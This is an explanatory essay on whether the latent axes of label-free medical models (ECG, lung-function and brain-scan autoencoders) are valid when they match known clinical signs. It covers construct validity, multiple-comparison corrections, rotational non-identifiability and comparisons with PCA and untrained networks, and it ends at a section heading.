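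Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test could measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl add that many successful predictions about very different things are stronger evidence than a few similar ones, because a rival explanation is unlikely to fit them all.

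Researchers can test a latent axis the same way. If FactorECG's ninth axis reflects late activation of the left ventricle, varying it should produce ECG changes that distinguish left from right bundle branch block, and the axis should help predict who benefits from resynchronization, both of which turned out to be true.

Medicine has an advantage here over psychology and most of AI. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends the same method for testing language models, but identifies building the network as the main challenge, especially for a construct as complex as reasoning. Cardiology already has much of its network. Physiology explains why a blocked bundle branch widens the QRS complex, and trials link the block to the effect of a pacemaker. An axis that matches the sign is therefore connected to both the physiology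 and the trial results.

How much of that knowledge carries over depends on how close the match is. Cronbach and Meehl warn that evidence about an old test applies to a new one only if the two correlate so highly that neither has much reliable variation of its own. The breathing-test axis that correlates with FVC at 0.96 shares about 92% of its variation with FVC and nearly meets this standard. The UK Biobank axis for QRS width shares only 44% of its variation with QRS width, so what cardiologists know about QRS width may not hold for the other 56%.

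Psychology also shows how easily a field can adopt the term "construct validity" without doing the work to establish it. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

### Agreement with the right things only

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, divide the evidence for validity into two kinds. Convergent validity means that independent methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. They treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows only reliability, but the more the methods differ, the more their agreement is evidence of validity.

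By this standard, much of the ECG evidence is closer to reliability than to validity. A latent axis and the machine's own PR interval come from the same ten-second recording, so their agreement shows that the encoder picked up something existing software already measures. Agreement with heart MRI is stronger evidence, because MRI shows the heart's shape and movement instead of its voltage. Agreement with genetic variants or with the later effect of a pacemaker is also more independent.

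An old animal study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed shows why discriminant evidence is needed. It measured hunger and thirst with an activity wheel and with an obstruction box. Hunger and thirst on the wheel correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each wheel measure correlated with itself on retesting (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger on the wheel and hunger on the box correlated at only 0.48. Much of the agreement between hunger and thirst came from the wheel, so anyone who looked only at the wheel results might have wrongly concluded that they were almost the same drive. Psychologists called such influences "apparatus factors". A medical representation that encodes which hospital or scanner produced the data fails the discriminant test in the same way.

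A convincing axis for the PR interval should follow the PR interval more closely than it follows QRS width, heart rate or the patient's age. The genetic comparison by Sieliwonczyk and colleagues provides convergent evidence but does not show this difference.

An axis also needs to measure one coherent thing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which applies these ideas to psychological research on language models, notes that correlations with outside measures mean little when the construct is incoherent. An axis that mixes bundle branch block with changes in the heart's recovery can correlate with both without measuring either one cleanly. *Comparison of Autoencoder Encodings for ECG Representation in Downstream Prediction Tasks* found that its prediction models used all 30 latent numbers about equally often, and it interprets this more hopefully, as an indication that each number holds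 some separate, intrinsic value. But the same pattern could appear if the information about each clinical sign were spread over all 30.

### Does it matter that nobody used the diagnoses?

The premise that nobody told the model the diagnosis matters only if evidence counts for more when nobody used it to build the theory or model in question. Philosophers call this view predictivism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts, William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes later argued that the timing adds nothing. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have other reasons for it, and that those reasons make it more credible.

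Most of the recent debate is about whether researchers used the evidence, not when they learned of it. Label-free models qualify under this definition because their training does not use the diagnosis, even when, as with bundle branch block, cardiologists knew about the condition long before anyone trained a VAE.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, explains the appeal of predictivism with an example about coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, reports the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. People Maher asked put the chance of heads on the hundredth toss at about a half in the first case and close to 1 in the second. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so the second person almost certainly has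 a reliable method.

Maher's reasoning applies only when nobody already knows how reliable the method is. Label-free training meets that condition, because nobody can be sure beforehand that compressing heartbeats will reveal disease. The comparison is weaker on the odds, because a model that must reconstruct a heartbeat can hardly avoid encoding something about QRS width. That match is therefore far less surprising than 99 lucky guesses.

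A more practical argument is that a representation cannot overfit diagnoses that played no part in its training. Overfitting means fitting a model to the quirks of one dataset. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) reviews several reasons for valuing successful predictions, and avoiding overfitting is among the clearest. But this advantage shrinks when researchers can check for overfitting directly. If a supervised model predicts well in new hospitals, it did not merely memorise its training labels either.

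A further complication is that a person usually decides what an axis means after looking at it, as van de Leur and colleagues did with FactorECG. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher John Worrall's account of such cases. Physicists can use the fringes in a light experiment to calculate the wavelength of sodium light, and the fringes then support that particular wavelength if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. In the same way, a traversal can support one reading of an axis over another if there is separate evidence that the axis means anything medical. The reading gains support of its own when it leads to a new prediction that succeeds.

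Fitting a description to data afterwards is sometimes legitimate. Deborah Mayo, another philosopher in the debate, points out that a hypothesis about a class's average test score can be built entirely from the scores, yet it could hardly fit them if it were false. Similarly, the close correlation between an axis and FVC is just as true even though nobody predicted it.

Predictivism can also conflict with computational reliabilism, the view that indicators of reliability can justify believing an algorithm's output even if nobody can follow its workings. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends it and counts established scientific knowledge as one such indicator. The paper compares models to microscopes, which people trust partly because their makers used the laws of optics. On this view, building medical knowledge into a model gives people more reason to trust it. The extra weight that Yeung and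 colleagues put on the QRS complex may well have produced a better model, but it made a match with QRS width less surprising and so weaker evidence.

### One body, many measurements

In *The Latent Space Hypothesis*, Patel (2025) proposes that scans, voice recordings, blood tests and gait measurements are partial views of one underlying physiological state. Patel cites models that predict heart disease from photographs of the retina, and attributes their success to the effect of diseased arteries on small vessels throughout the body. If doctors and models are observing the same physiology, a valid model should often find the signs doctors already know.

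The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a similar claim about neural networks in general, has had a mixed reception. It holds that as networks grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the two representations being compared are unrelated. Wider representations score higher by chance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the pair with the highest score.

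To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing of items between the two representations and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. If medical models behave similarly, they may agree on which patients are alike without agreeing on any axis. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) is more sceptical, and warns that anyone relying on the original hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation.

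The medical evidence also counts against a simple version of Patel's view. *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data* (2026) found that two representations of the same clinical data could predict about equally well but differ substantially in how faithfully they preserved the relationships between patients. VAEs consistently preserved these relationships less faithfully than the alternatives. If all good models converged on one representation of physiology, equally predictive models should not differ this much.

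Patel does not treat the hypothesis as a substitute for testing. He writes that rigorous evidence of safety and efficacy should come before a complete understanding of mechanisms, and that "synthesis alone does not constitute validation". He also accepts that different hospitals could train equally accurate models that organise their latent spaces differently.

### How much is a match worth?

Bayes' rule turns the argument into a calculation. Let V mean that the model is valid for its stated use, and M that one of its axes matches a known disease feature. Then:

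P(V | M) = P(M | V) × P(V) / [P(M | V) × P(V) + P(M | not V) × P(not V)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a hospital gives the model a 0.5 probability of being valid before seeing the match, and a valid model would match 90% of the time. If an invalid model would match 30% of the time, the match raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. If an invalid model would match 80% of the time, the match raises it only to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53.

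| Chance that an invalid model would match (invented) | Probability of validity after a match | Probability of validity after no match |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the 80% row, a failed match changes the probability much more than a successful one, so a conspicuous sign is more useful for detecting a flawed model than for supporting a valid one. An ECG model with no trace of QRS width probably has something wrong with it, but finding that trace is only weak evidence that the model is valid. Weak matches also add up slowly. Ten independent matches from the 80% row would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.76, roughly as much as a single match from the 30% row. Real matches are rarely independent, since features such as heart rate and the QT interval change together.

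The 80% figure, which may look pessimistic, depends on what an invalid model is like. The argument's third premise compares the model with one that learned only noise or artefacts. That comparison is easy to pass, because a network that had learned only noise could not rebuild a heartbeat. The more realistic worry is a model that compresses the tracing faithfully but fails at its stated job, such as choosing patients for a pacemaker. That model would probably also have an axis for QRS width, because encoding such a large change in voltage makes any reconstruction of the tracing much more accurate.

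Researchers can get a rough idea of this probability by trying a simpler method on the same data. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data with weighted sums of the original measurements, chosen to preserve as much variation as possible. Yun and colleagues compared it with their VAE. For the breathing curves, five PCA components led to 412 genetic loci, of which 96% were already known, while the five VAE axes led to 575, of which 89% were already known. The pulse curves showed the same pattern. Finding more loci is an advantage of the VAE, but the simpler method was enough to produce loci that were mostly already known.

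A match is better evidence of validity when simpler compression misses it. *ECG Latent Feature Extraction with Autoencoders for Downstream Prediction Tasks* (2025) reports that its autoencoders retained more clinically relevant information than PCA did, as shown by better prediction of bundle branch block and reduced ejection fraction. The coving that Yun and colleagues found in breathing curves is also stronger evidence than most matches, because they had steered the model away from the usual lung measures.

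### Can familiar features vouch for unfamiliar ones?

If an axis follows FVC almost exactly, a doctor could use FVC instead. A new model is most likely to add information through the axes that match no known measure, but alignment gives no direct evidence that those axes are valid.

Maher's other example suggests that some confidence should carry over. In 1871, Dmitri Mendeleev used his table of 62 known elements to predict three undiscovered ones. After the first, gallium, was discovered, chemists became much more confident in the other two predictions. One more element added little to the evidence from the 62, so Maher concludes that chemists had gained confidence in Mendeleev's method. By the same reasoning, matches on familiar axes could support the training method and, through it, the unfamiliar axes. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about a career-interest test. If thirty of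 its scores had each predicted people's later occupations as the theory implied, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first.

But in both examples, a common pattern or theory connects the cases. The philosopher Marc Lange gives an example with no such connection, in which evidence that the sun contains helium does nothing to show that 17 is prime, even if someone joins the two claims in one sentence. The axes of a VAE are an intermediate case, connected by the fact that they all help to rebuild the data. Success with the familiar axes therefore suggests that the unfamiliar ones also capture real variation in the signal, though that variation could still come from body build or electrode position.

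The best response to unfamiliar axes is to treat them as hypotheses. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) separates discovery from justification. Opacity is a serious problem when a doctor must justify a diagnosis by a model's output, but it matters less when the output only suggests something for researchers to test. Cronbach and Meehl similarly say that a psychological test that lacks evidence can at best suggest ideas about a person, which other evidence must then confirm.

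Researchers can test unfamiliar axes directly, without relying on the familiar features found alongside them. Yun and colleagues statistically removed the expert lung measures, along with factors such as age, sex, height and smoking, from their axes, and what remained still correlated with several groups of other traits and health records in the UK Biobank. The two axes they had steered away from the usual measures were also associated with survival. Support for Glyph's unnamed liver pattern likewise came from direct testing, since its links with later diagnoses recurred in new patients.

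### When the established sign is wrong

The argument also depends on medicine being right about the feature. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an accepted standard may be no better than the test it is used to check. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. The same problem arises in cardiology, where the four specialists who looked for left bundle branch block in the same ECGs agreed only weakly. An axis that reproduced one specialist's readings perfectly would disagree with many of the others'.

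The thermometer came to be trusted more than the sense of touch, the standard it was first checked against. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first had reason to take the mercury column seriously because it agreed with how hot things felt. Then it turned out that observers agreed better about the column than about their sensations, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained the link between heat and expansion. The regularities found later, rather than the initial agreement, justified preferring the thermometer to touch. A latent axis could overtake a clinical sign in the same way, as the ninth FactorECG axis may have begun to do in Virginia.

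This process does not correct a bias that the model and the sign share. Suppose doctors defined what counts as a normal measurement mainly from one population, and developers then trained a model on records from the same population. The axis and the sign could agree closely, yet both mislead doctors about everyone else. More data from that population would only make the agreement look stronger. Campbell and Fiske's demand for independent methods therefore applies to the choice of patients as well.

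A disagreement can be just as hard to interpret. Patel accepts that a group of patients that cuts across existing diagnoses could reflect a real biological connection, biased measurement or the mix of people in the data. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what a doctor should do when an AI system reaches a different conclusion. Computational reliabilism seems to favour whichever is more reliable, but the paper argues that this is difficult to establish. Later outcomes, such as the change in heart size that the Virginia study measured, can settle some of these disagreements.

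## Could the agreement come from chance or from the choice of axes?

A match between an axis and a clinical sign is weak evidence if it would probably have turned up anyway. Researchers who compare many axes with many signs will find some matches by chance. The axes also partly reflect how the model lays out its latent space, so a clear match can depend on an arbitrary choice of direction.

### How many matches does chance produce?

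Suppose researchers compare 32 latent axes with 20 clinical features in 200 patients, which gives 32 × 20 = 640 correlations. Even if no axis is related to any feature, the correlations will differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√200, or 0.071.

A correlation passes a test at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which here means above about 0.14 or below about -0.14. By chance alone, 5% of the 640 correlations would be expected to pass, or 32, an average of one per axis.

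The largest of the 640 correlations will be well above 0.14. If the tests are independent and each correlation has probability p of exceeding some limit, the chance that all 640 stay within it is (1 − p)^640. This equals one half when p is about 0.0011, which corresponds to a limit of 3.27 standard deviations. Since the standard deviation is 0.071, the largest correlation is typically near 3.27 × 0.071, or 0.23.

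The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each correlation must then have a p-value below 0.05/640, or about 0.00008, which corresponds to 3.95 standard deviations and a correlation of about 0.28. This keeps the chance of any false match at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

| | Standard deviations | Correlation, 200 patients | Correlation, 42,000 volunteers |
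|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a 5% test | 1.96 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| Typical largest of 640 by chance | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.016 |
| Passes after Bonferroni correction | 3.95 | 0.28 | 0.019 |

Chance cannot explain the strongest ECG matches. In about 42,000 UK Biobank volunteers, one axis correlates with the PR interval at 0.76, some forty times the corrected significance threshold. But in a group that large, a correlation of 0.02 is also significant, though it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation. In a very large study, the size of a correlation is therefore a much better measure of a match than its statistical significance.

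Clinical features are related to one another, as heart rate and the QT interval are, so false matches tend to come in clusters. Researchers can allow for this by shuffling the clinical records among the patients a thousand times and recording the largest correlation each time. A real match should have a stronger correlation than nearly all of those recorded.

Both methods require counting the comparisons, which is possible with a correlation table but not with a traversal. A cardiologist who looks at a drawing of a changing heartbeat compares it with every sign they know, and nobody can say how many that is. Visual matches therefore need a different check, such as asking cardiologists who don't know the proposed name to describe the same drawing.

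### A cautionary tale from brain scans

Brain imaging has the same problem on a larger scale, because an atlas offers over a hundred regions to match. In *Latent Space Projections and Atlases, a Cautionary Tale in Deep Neuroimaging*, Gorriz, Segovia and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder without diagnoses on grey-matter images from 818 people who were healthy, had Alzheimer's disease or had mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's. They reduced the latent features to a few axes and correlated each axis with the average grey-matter signal in 116 brain regions.

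They point out that with 300 people, a correlation of just 0.11 is statistically significant, although it accounts for about 1.2% of the variation. To show the effect of correction, they plotted the same correlations three times, for healthy people and people whose impairment later became Alzheimer's. The raw values made many regions look important. A significance test removed many of these links, and a further correction with statistical agnostic regression, which takes account of effect size and the number of comparisons, removed more.

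The team also tested whether each link between an axis and a region helped to separate the diagnostic groups. A link passed if a cautious upper limit on the classification error was below 50%, the error rate of guessing. When the team used PCA to choose the axes and compared healthy people with people who had Alzheimer's, all 116 regions passed on each of the first two axes. This is strong evidence that the groups differ, but it gives no reason to name either axis after a particular region.

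In the comparison between healthy people and people with mild impairment, no region passed on any PCA axis, but all 116 passed when the team chose the axes by partial least squares, which uses the diagnoses. Gorriz and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

The team's interpretation of the mild-impairment results also deserves caution. With t-SNE, a method for drawing complex data as a map, 63 of 1,044 links (6%) met the team's criterion. An ordinary 5% test would pass about 52 by chance, although the team's criterion is meant to be stricter. No region met it on more than three of the nine t-SNE axes. The paper cites earlier research linking several of these regions to Alzheimer's and treats the agreement as support. But so many studies have linked parts of the brain to Alzheimer's that some would probably support a random selection of regions too.

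### From a good score to a limit on the error

An axis can also seem to match a disease because it separates a small group of patients well. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, asks how bad the true error could be, given the error that researchers observed. The simplest answer comes from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ R̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R is the error rate in the whole population, R̂ is the observed error rate, n is the number of patients and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong.

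Suppose a fixed rule based on one axis misclassifies 20% of 200 independent patients whose data were not used to build it. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Dividing by 400, twice the number of patients, gives 0.0075, and the square root is about 0.087. Adding this margin to the observed 20% shows that the true error could be as high as about 29%.

If the researchers tried eight axes on those 200 patients and reported the best, they must divide the 5% among eight tests. Then ln(8/0.05) is about 5.08, the added margin is 0.113 and the limit rises to about 31%. If they picked the best of 4,285 features, the number in Glyph, the limit would be about 37%. Searching widely raises the limit surprisingly little if the researchers count every candidate. The limit is not valid if they leave some out, for example by trying several models and counting only the one they report.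 It also assumes that future patients come from the same population, and a new scanner can break that assumption.

Gorriz applied such limits to a label-free autoencoder that compressed each brain scan into eight numbers, one for each axis. Gorriz trained the autoencoder and the classifiers on scans from 282 people, half of them with Alzheimer's, and used another 94 people as a check. Classifiers using a single axis distinguished people with Alzheimer's from healthy people with errors of 28% to 36% among the 94. When Gorriz shuffled the diagnoses, the average limits on the error rose above 50%, as expected if the original result depended on a real link with disease.

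The ranking of the axes was much less reliable. The fourth axis had the lowest error among the 282 people but came sixth among the 94, where the third axis did best. Singling out the fourth as "the Alzheimer's axis" would therefore have mostly reflected noise in the ranking.

A stricter limit on the error rate, which accounts for the classifier having been fitted to the same people, was between 44% and 50% for the separate axes. For all eight axes together it was 53%, worse than guessing, even though the combined classifier misclassified only 29% of the check group. The limit was higher because using more axes gave the classifier more freedom to fit the data by luck.

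Gorriz warns that none of the eight numbers can be identified with the hippocampus, a region important for memory, or with any other structure. Each number summarises the whole brain, and all eight carry information about the diagnosis. Alzheimer's shrinks many regions together, so it would be unsurprising if any of the eight numbers correlated with the size of the hippocampus.

### Rotating the axes

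Large samples remove most chance agreement, but they do not determine which directions count as axes. The VAE's prior is the same in every direction, so rotating the latent space and having the decoder undo the rotation before it generates a heartbeat leaves the fit to the data unchanged.

To prove this, let U be a rotation matrix, so UᵀU = I, and let z′ = Uz be the rotated latent numbers. The new decoder is p′(x|z′) = p(x|Uᵀz′).

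1. The prior density is p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) exp(−‖z‖²/2), where d is the number of axes. It depends only on the distance of z from the origin.
2. A rotation preserves that distance, because ‖Uz‖² = zᵀUᵀUz = ‖z‖². It also preserves volume, so z′ has the same standard normal distribution as z.
3. The probability that the new model gives to a beat x is p′(x) = ∫ p(x|Uᵀz′) p(z′) dz′. Substituting z′ = Uz turns this into ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, which is p(x).

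Suppose one axis is exactly the PR interval and another is exactly QRS width, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unrelated to each other. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives:

- new axis 1 = (PR − QRS)/√2
- new axis 2 = (PR + QRS)/√2

Each new axis correlates with both measurements at 0.71, ignoring signs. A patient with a PR interval two standard deviations above average and an average QRS width moves from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41). No information is lost, since adding the two new numbers and dividing by √2 gives back the PR interval. An ordinary logistic regression that uses both axes would make the same predictions as before, but neither axis has a simple clinical name any more.

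A model can therefore contain everything a cardiologist would look for even if none of its axes is readable. More importantly for trust, two models can fit the data and predict equally well when only one produces the tidy pictures that persuade a doctor.

### Why VAEs still prefer some directions

This problem was known before VAEs existed, since Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that observations alone generally cannot identify independent causes that combine nonlinearly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues made the same point about modern representation learning in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), when many researchers hoped to disentangle data without labels.

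Their theorem covers any prior in which the latent numbers are independent. Every such model has infinitely many alternatives that give the same distribution of data, but in which changing one of the original causes changes every latent number. A method that uses only the data cannot tell these models apart. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that the result also holds for priors that a rotation would change, such as a uniform distribution over a cube, so it does not depend on the rotational symmetry of the normal distribution.

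Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of artificial images whose true causes they knew. They used six methods, six settings of each and 50 random starting points per setting. The starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick the well-disentangled models without labels. The means of the latent numbers, which researchers usually analyse, were correlated even when the noisy versions were not.

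The theorem rules out success on arbitrary data, but a method can still succeed when its built-in preferences suit the data. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) identified such a preference in ordinary VAEs in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. The rotation proof concerns only the likelihood of the data, which stays the same when the axes are rotated. Training also restricts the encoder to adding separate noise to each axis. Developers adopted this restriction largely for convenience, but it makes training favor some axes over others.

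As an invented example, suppose the decoder needs QRS width with a noise level of 0.1 but can tolerate 0.5 in the PR interval. If each measurement has its own axis, the encoder can set the two noise levels separately. After a 45-degree rotation, noise on either axis affects both measurements, so the encoder must reduce the noise to 0.1 on both axes to keep QRS width as precise as before. This raises the information penalty by about 1.5 nats per heartbeat (with β at 1), so training pushes the axes back into alignment with the measurements.

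This supports the explanation that Burgess and colleagues proposed for the β-VAE's tidy axes. It also shows that the preference disappears when the decoder needs both measurements with equal precision, because the 45-degree version then has no higher loss than the original.

The directions that a VAE tends to learn resemble those of PCA, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them. Large variation can have more than one cause. If tall people tend to have both a different heart position and a larger heart, one direction may capture the combined effect on the voltage better than two separate ones. The breathing-test axes were stable across training runs, which fits this account. This stability shows that the VAE reliably finds certain directions, but not that each direction is one physiological process.

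Kalinin (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different analysis in *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces*. The separate noise can align patterns in the data with the axes, but this alignment "does not by itself imply separation of physical factors".

Kalinin's analysis of a simplified VAE also gives a reason to be careful with traversals. When the data fall into a few classes, each with one typical example, the best possible decoder outputs a weighted average of those examples wherever the classes overlap. A traversal between two classes therefore passes through blends of the two, even if no real case looks like that. Distances are misleading too, because the separation between classes grows only roughly with the logarithm of how different they are.

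Real heartbeats vary more continuously than this. Still, the smooth change from left to right bundle branch block along FactorECG's ninth axis could partly come from averaging two kinds of patient. A patient halfway along the axis does not necessarily have a mild form of either block.

### What would pin the axes down?

Researchers can make the axes less arbitrary by giving the model more information. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) concludes that identifying the right model takes either supervision or further assumptions built into the method. Locatello and colleagues list several kinds of extra information from earlier work, including known relations between samples and the order of frames in a video. A medical equivalent might be two tracings from the same patient, one with a pacemaker on and one with it off. Much about the patient stays the same between them,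 so a model could learn to give the difference its own axis.

A few labels would also help, for example in choosing among trained models. But if researchers select an axis because it matches the PR interval, they can't count that match as an independent discovery. The extra weight that Yeung and colleagues gave to the QRS complex had a similar drawback.

### Naming an axis after the fact

Most medical axes get their names after training, when someone looks through the correlations and picks the best one. The name doesn't show how good the match was. In *Deep Generative Model of Macrophage Immune Response for Hepato-intestinal Tumor Therapy Optimization*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE with 64 axes on data from patients with digestive cancers. They studied macrophages, immune cells that can fight a tumour (in the M1 state) or protect it (in the M2 state).

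Their first axis correlated with a score for M1 at 0.72 and with a score for M2 at −0.68. They concluded that such axes leave "no ambiguity as to what they represent". But at a correlation of 0.72, the M1 score accounts for only about half of the variation in the axis. The other half could reflect tumour type, the laboratory or something else. In the rotation example, axes that mixed two unrelated measurements in equal parts had a correlation of 0.71 with each, which is almost as high. The correlation of −0.68 adds less evidence than it seems to, because a score for one state will often fall as a score for the other rises.

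Zhou and colleagues trained their model partly to predict treatment response and survival, and part of its encoder scores macrophages by their state before the VAE compresses the data. This design makes an axis related to the M1 and M2 macrophage states much less surprising, although they also write that the axes needed no explicit supervision.

Researchers can just as easily give a weak result a convincing name. In *Variational autoencoders learn transferrable representations of metabolomics data*, Gomari, Schweickart and colleagues (2022) trained a VAE on 217 substances in 4,644 blood samples and obtained 18 axes. They tested the axes in 85 people with acute myeloid leukaemia. The best axis separated those who responded fully to treatment from those who did not respond, with a p-value of 0.027. If no axis were related to treatment response and the axes were independent, the best of 18 would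 have a p-value this low about 39% of the time.

Gomari and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not survive correction for multiple tests and needs replication. They also offer a biological explanation, which links fats that contribute to the axis with the way the leukaemia drug acts on cell membranes. The explanation is plausible, but with hundreds of substances and a large medical literature to draw on, they could probably have found a plausible explanation for many of the other axes too.

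Researchers would be safer treating an axis's name as a prediction. They can choose the name using one group of patients, write down what else should be true if the name is right, and test that in another group. They can also report the axis's correlations with every clinical feature they tried, so that readers can see whether the chosen feature stands out. Naming an axis after QRS width is better justified if the axis correlates with QRS width at 0.66 and with nothing else above 0.1 than if it correlates with five measurements at 0.6.

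### Training again and trying simpler methods

Repeating the training from new random starting points shows which axes depend on chance. The order and sign of the axes can change between runs, so researchers first have to match the axes that agree most closely. They should also check how well all the axes together predict each clinical feature. If the joint prediction is stable but the single axes are not, the model captures the information in each run but along different directions. FactorECG's ninth axis, for example, changed when its developers retrained the model.

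Sparse autoencoders also vary between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) used language models to compare autoencoder runs that differed only in their random starting weights, pairing features with an algorithm that finds the best overall matching. Some features from one run had no counterpart in another, though many of these were easy to interpret. An interpretable feature therefore may not reappear in another run, and a single run probably misses other meaningful features. Runs shared more features when the language model or the autoencoder was smaller.

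Yun and colleagues used PCA as a simpler comparison for breathing curves. Gomari and colleagues did the same for blood samples, applying both kinds of axes to 358 people in a diabetes study. The best VAE axis separated people with and without type 2 diabetes with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻²², compared with 2.1 × 10⁻²⁰ for the best PCA axis. The VAE did somewhat better, but both results are very strong evidence of a difference between the groups. Glucose, which defines the disease, contributed most to the VAE axis, and the team found that some single substances were associated with the diseases about as strongly as the axes were.

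The VAE had a clearer advantage over PCA with HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over recent months. The p-values were 6.2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for the VAE and 1.1 × 10⁻³⁰ for PCA. This difference is better evidence of what the VAE adds than the match with diabetes itself.

### What an untrained network can match

A network with random weights has learned nothing about medicine. If its features match clinical signs almost as well as a trained network's do, the match mainly reflects the input data and the size of the search. Recent experiments of this kind on language models have raised doubts about sparse autoencoders.

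Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting models. Another language model described each feature, and the team tested how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for random and trained models. As a control, the team replaced a trained model's input words with random noise, and the scores fell to about chance. The test was therefore detecting real structure, but much of that structure was in the text and passes through even an untrained network.

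The features themselves did differ. Those from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words or word fragments, while those from the trained models became less tied to single words in the later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also wider for smaller models. Heap and colleagues note that earlier studies of chess-playing models and of very small language models found a clear advantage for trained networks. They recommend routinely comparing trained networks with random ones and measuring how abstract the features are.

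In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact but fixed some of the sparse autoencoder's weights at random values, or kept them close to their random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests.

| Test | Restricted version | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
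| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, since the true features of real data are never known. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, four types of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If the same holds for medical data, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct an ECG model's internal numbers well but miss the features of rare diseases. FactorECG was similarly worst at rebuilding uncommon rhythms.

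Language differs from heartbeats, so these results do not show that medical features are empty, but they do suggest comparing the medical scores with scores from untrained networks. In ECG-InterpBench, the best-matching sparse features had average correlations of 0.29 to 0.44 with ECG measurements. Researchers could run the same search on networks of the same design with random weights. The untrained score would probably be above zero, because a QRS complex that is twice as wide will change the internal numbers of almost any network that receives it. An untrained score of 0.10 would mean that most of the agreement was due to training, while a score of 0.28 would mean that training had added almost nothing to the weakest of the six models.

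## Can a representation match disease features and also encode the hospital?

A representation can do both, and those of models that read microscope images of tissue usually do. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) tested 20 such models in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. A simple classifier using one model's internal numbers could tell tumour from normal tissue with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the model. A simple classifier could also identify the medical centre that supplied the tissue from the same numbers, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00.

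Training without diagnosis labels does not prevent this problem, although developers sometimes treat it as protection. Van de Leur and colleagues write that because FactorECG encodes heartbeats without human interference, the process "does not suffer from assumptions or biases". This is true only in the narrow sense that no doctor's diagnoses shaped the encoder. They also write that FactorECG has probably absorbed the patients' age and sex, and its first version worked only with beats from one manufacturer's system. People also chose which hospital supplied the training data, how to build a median beat and how to measure reconstruction error.

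### Why label-free training keeps artefacts

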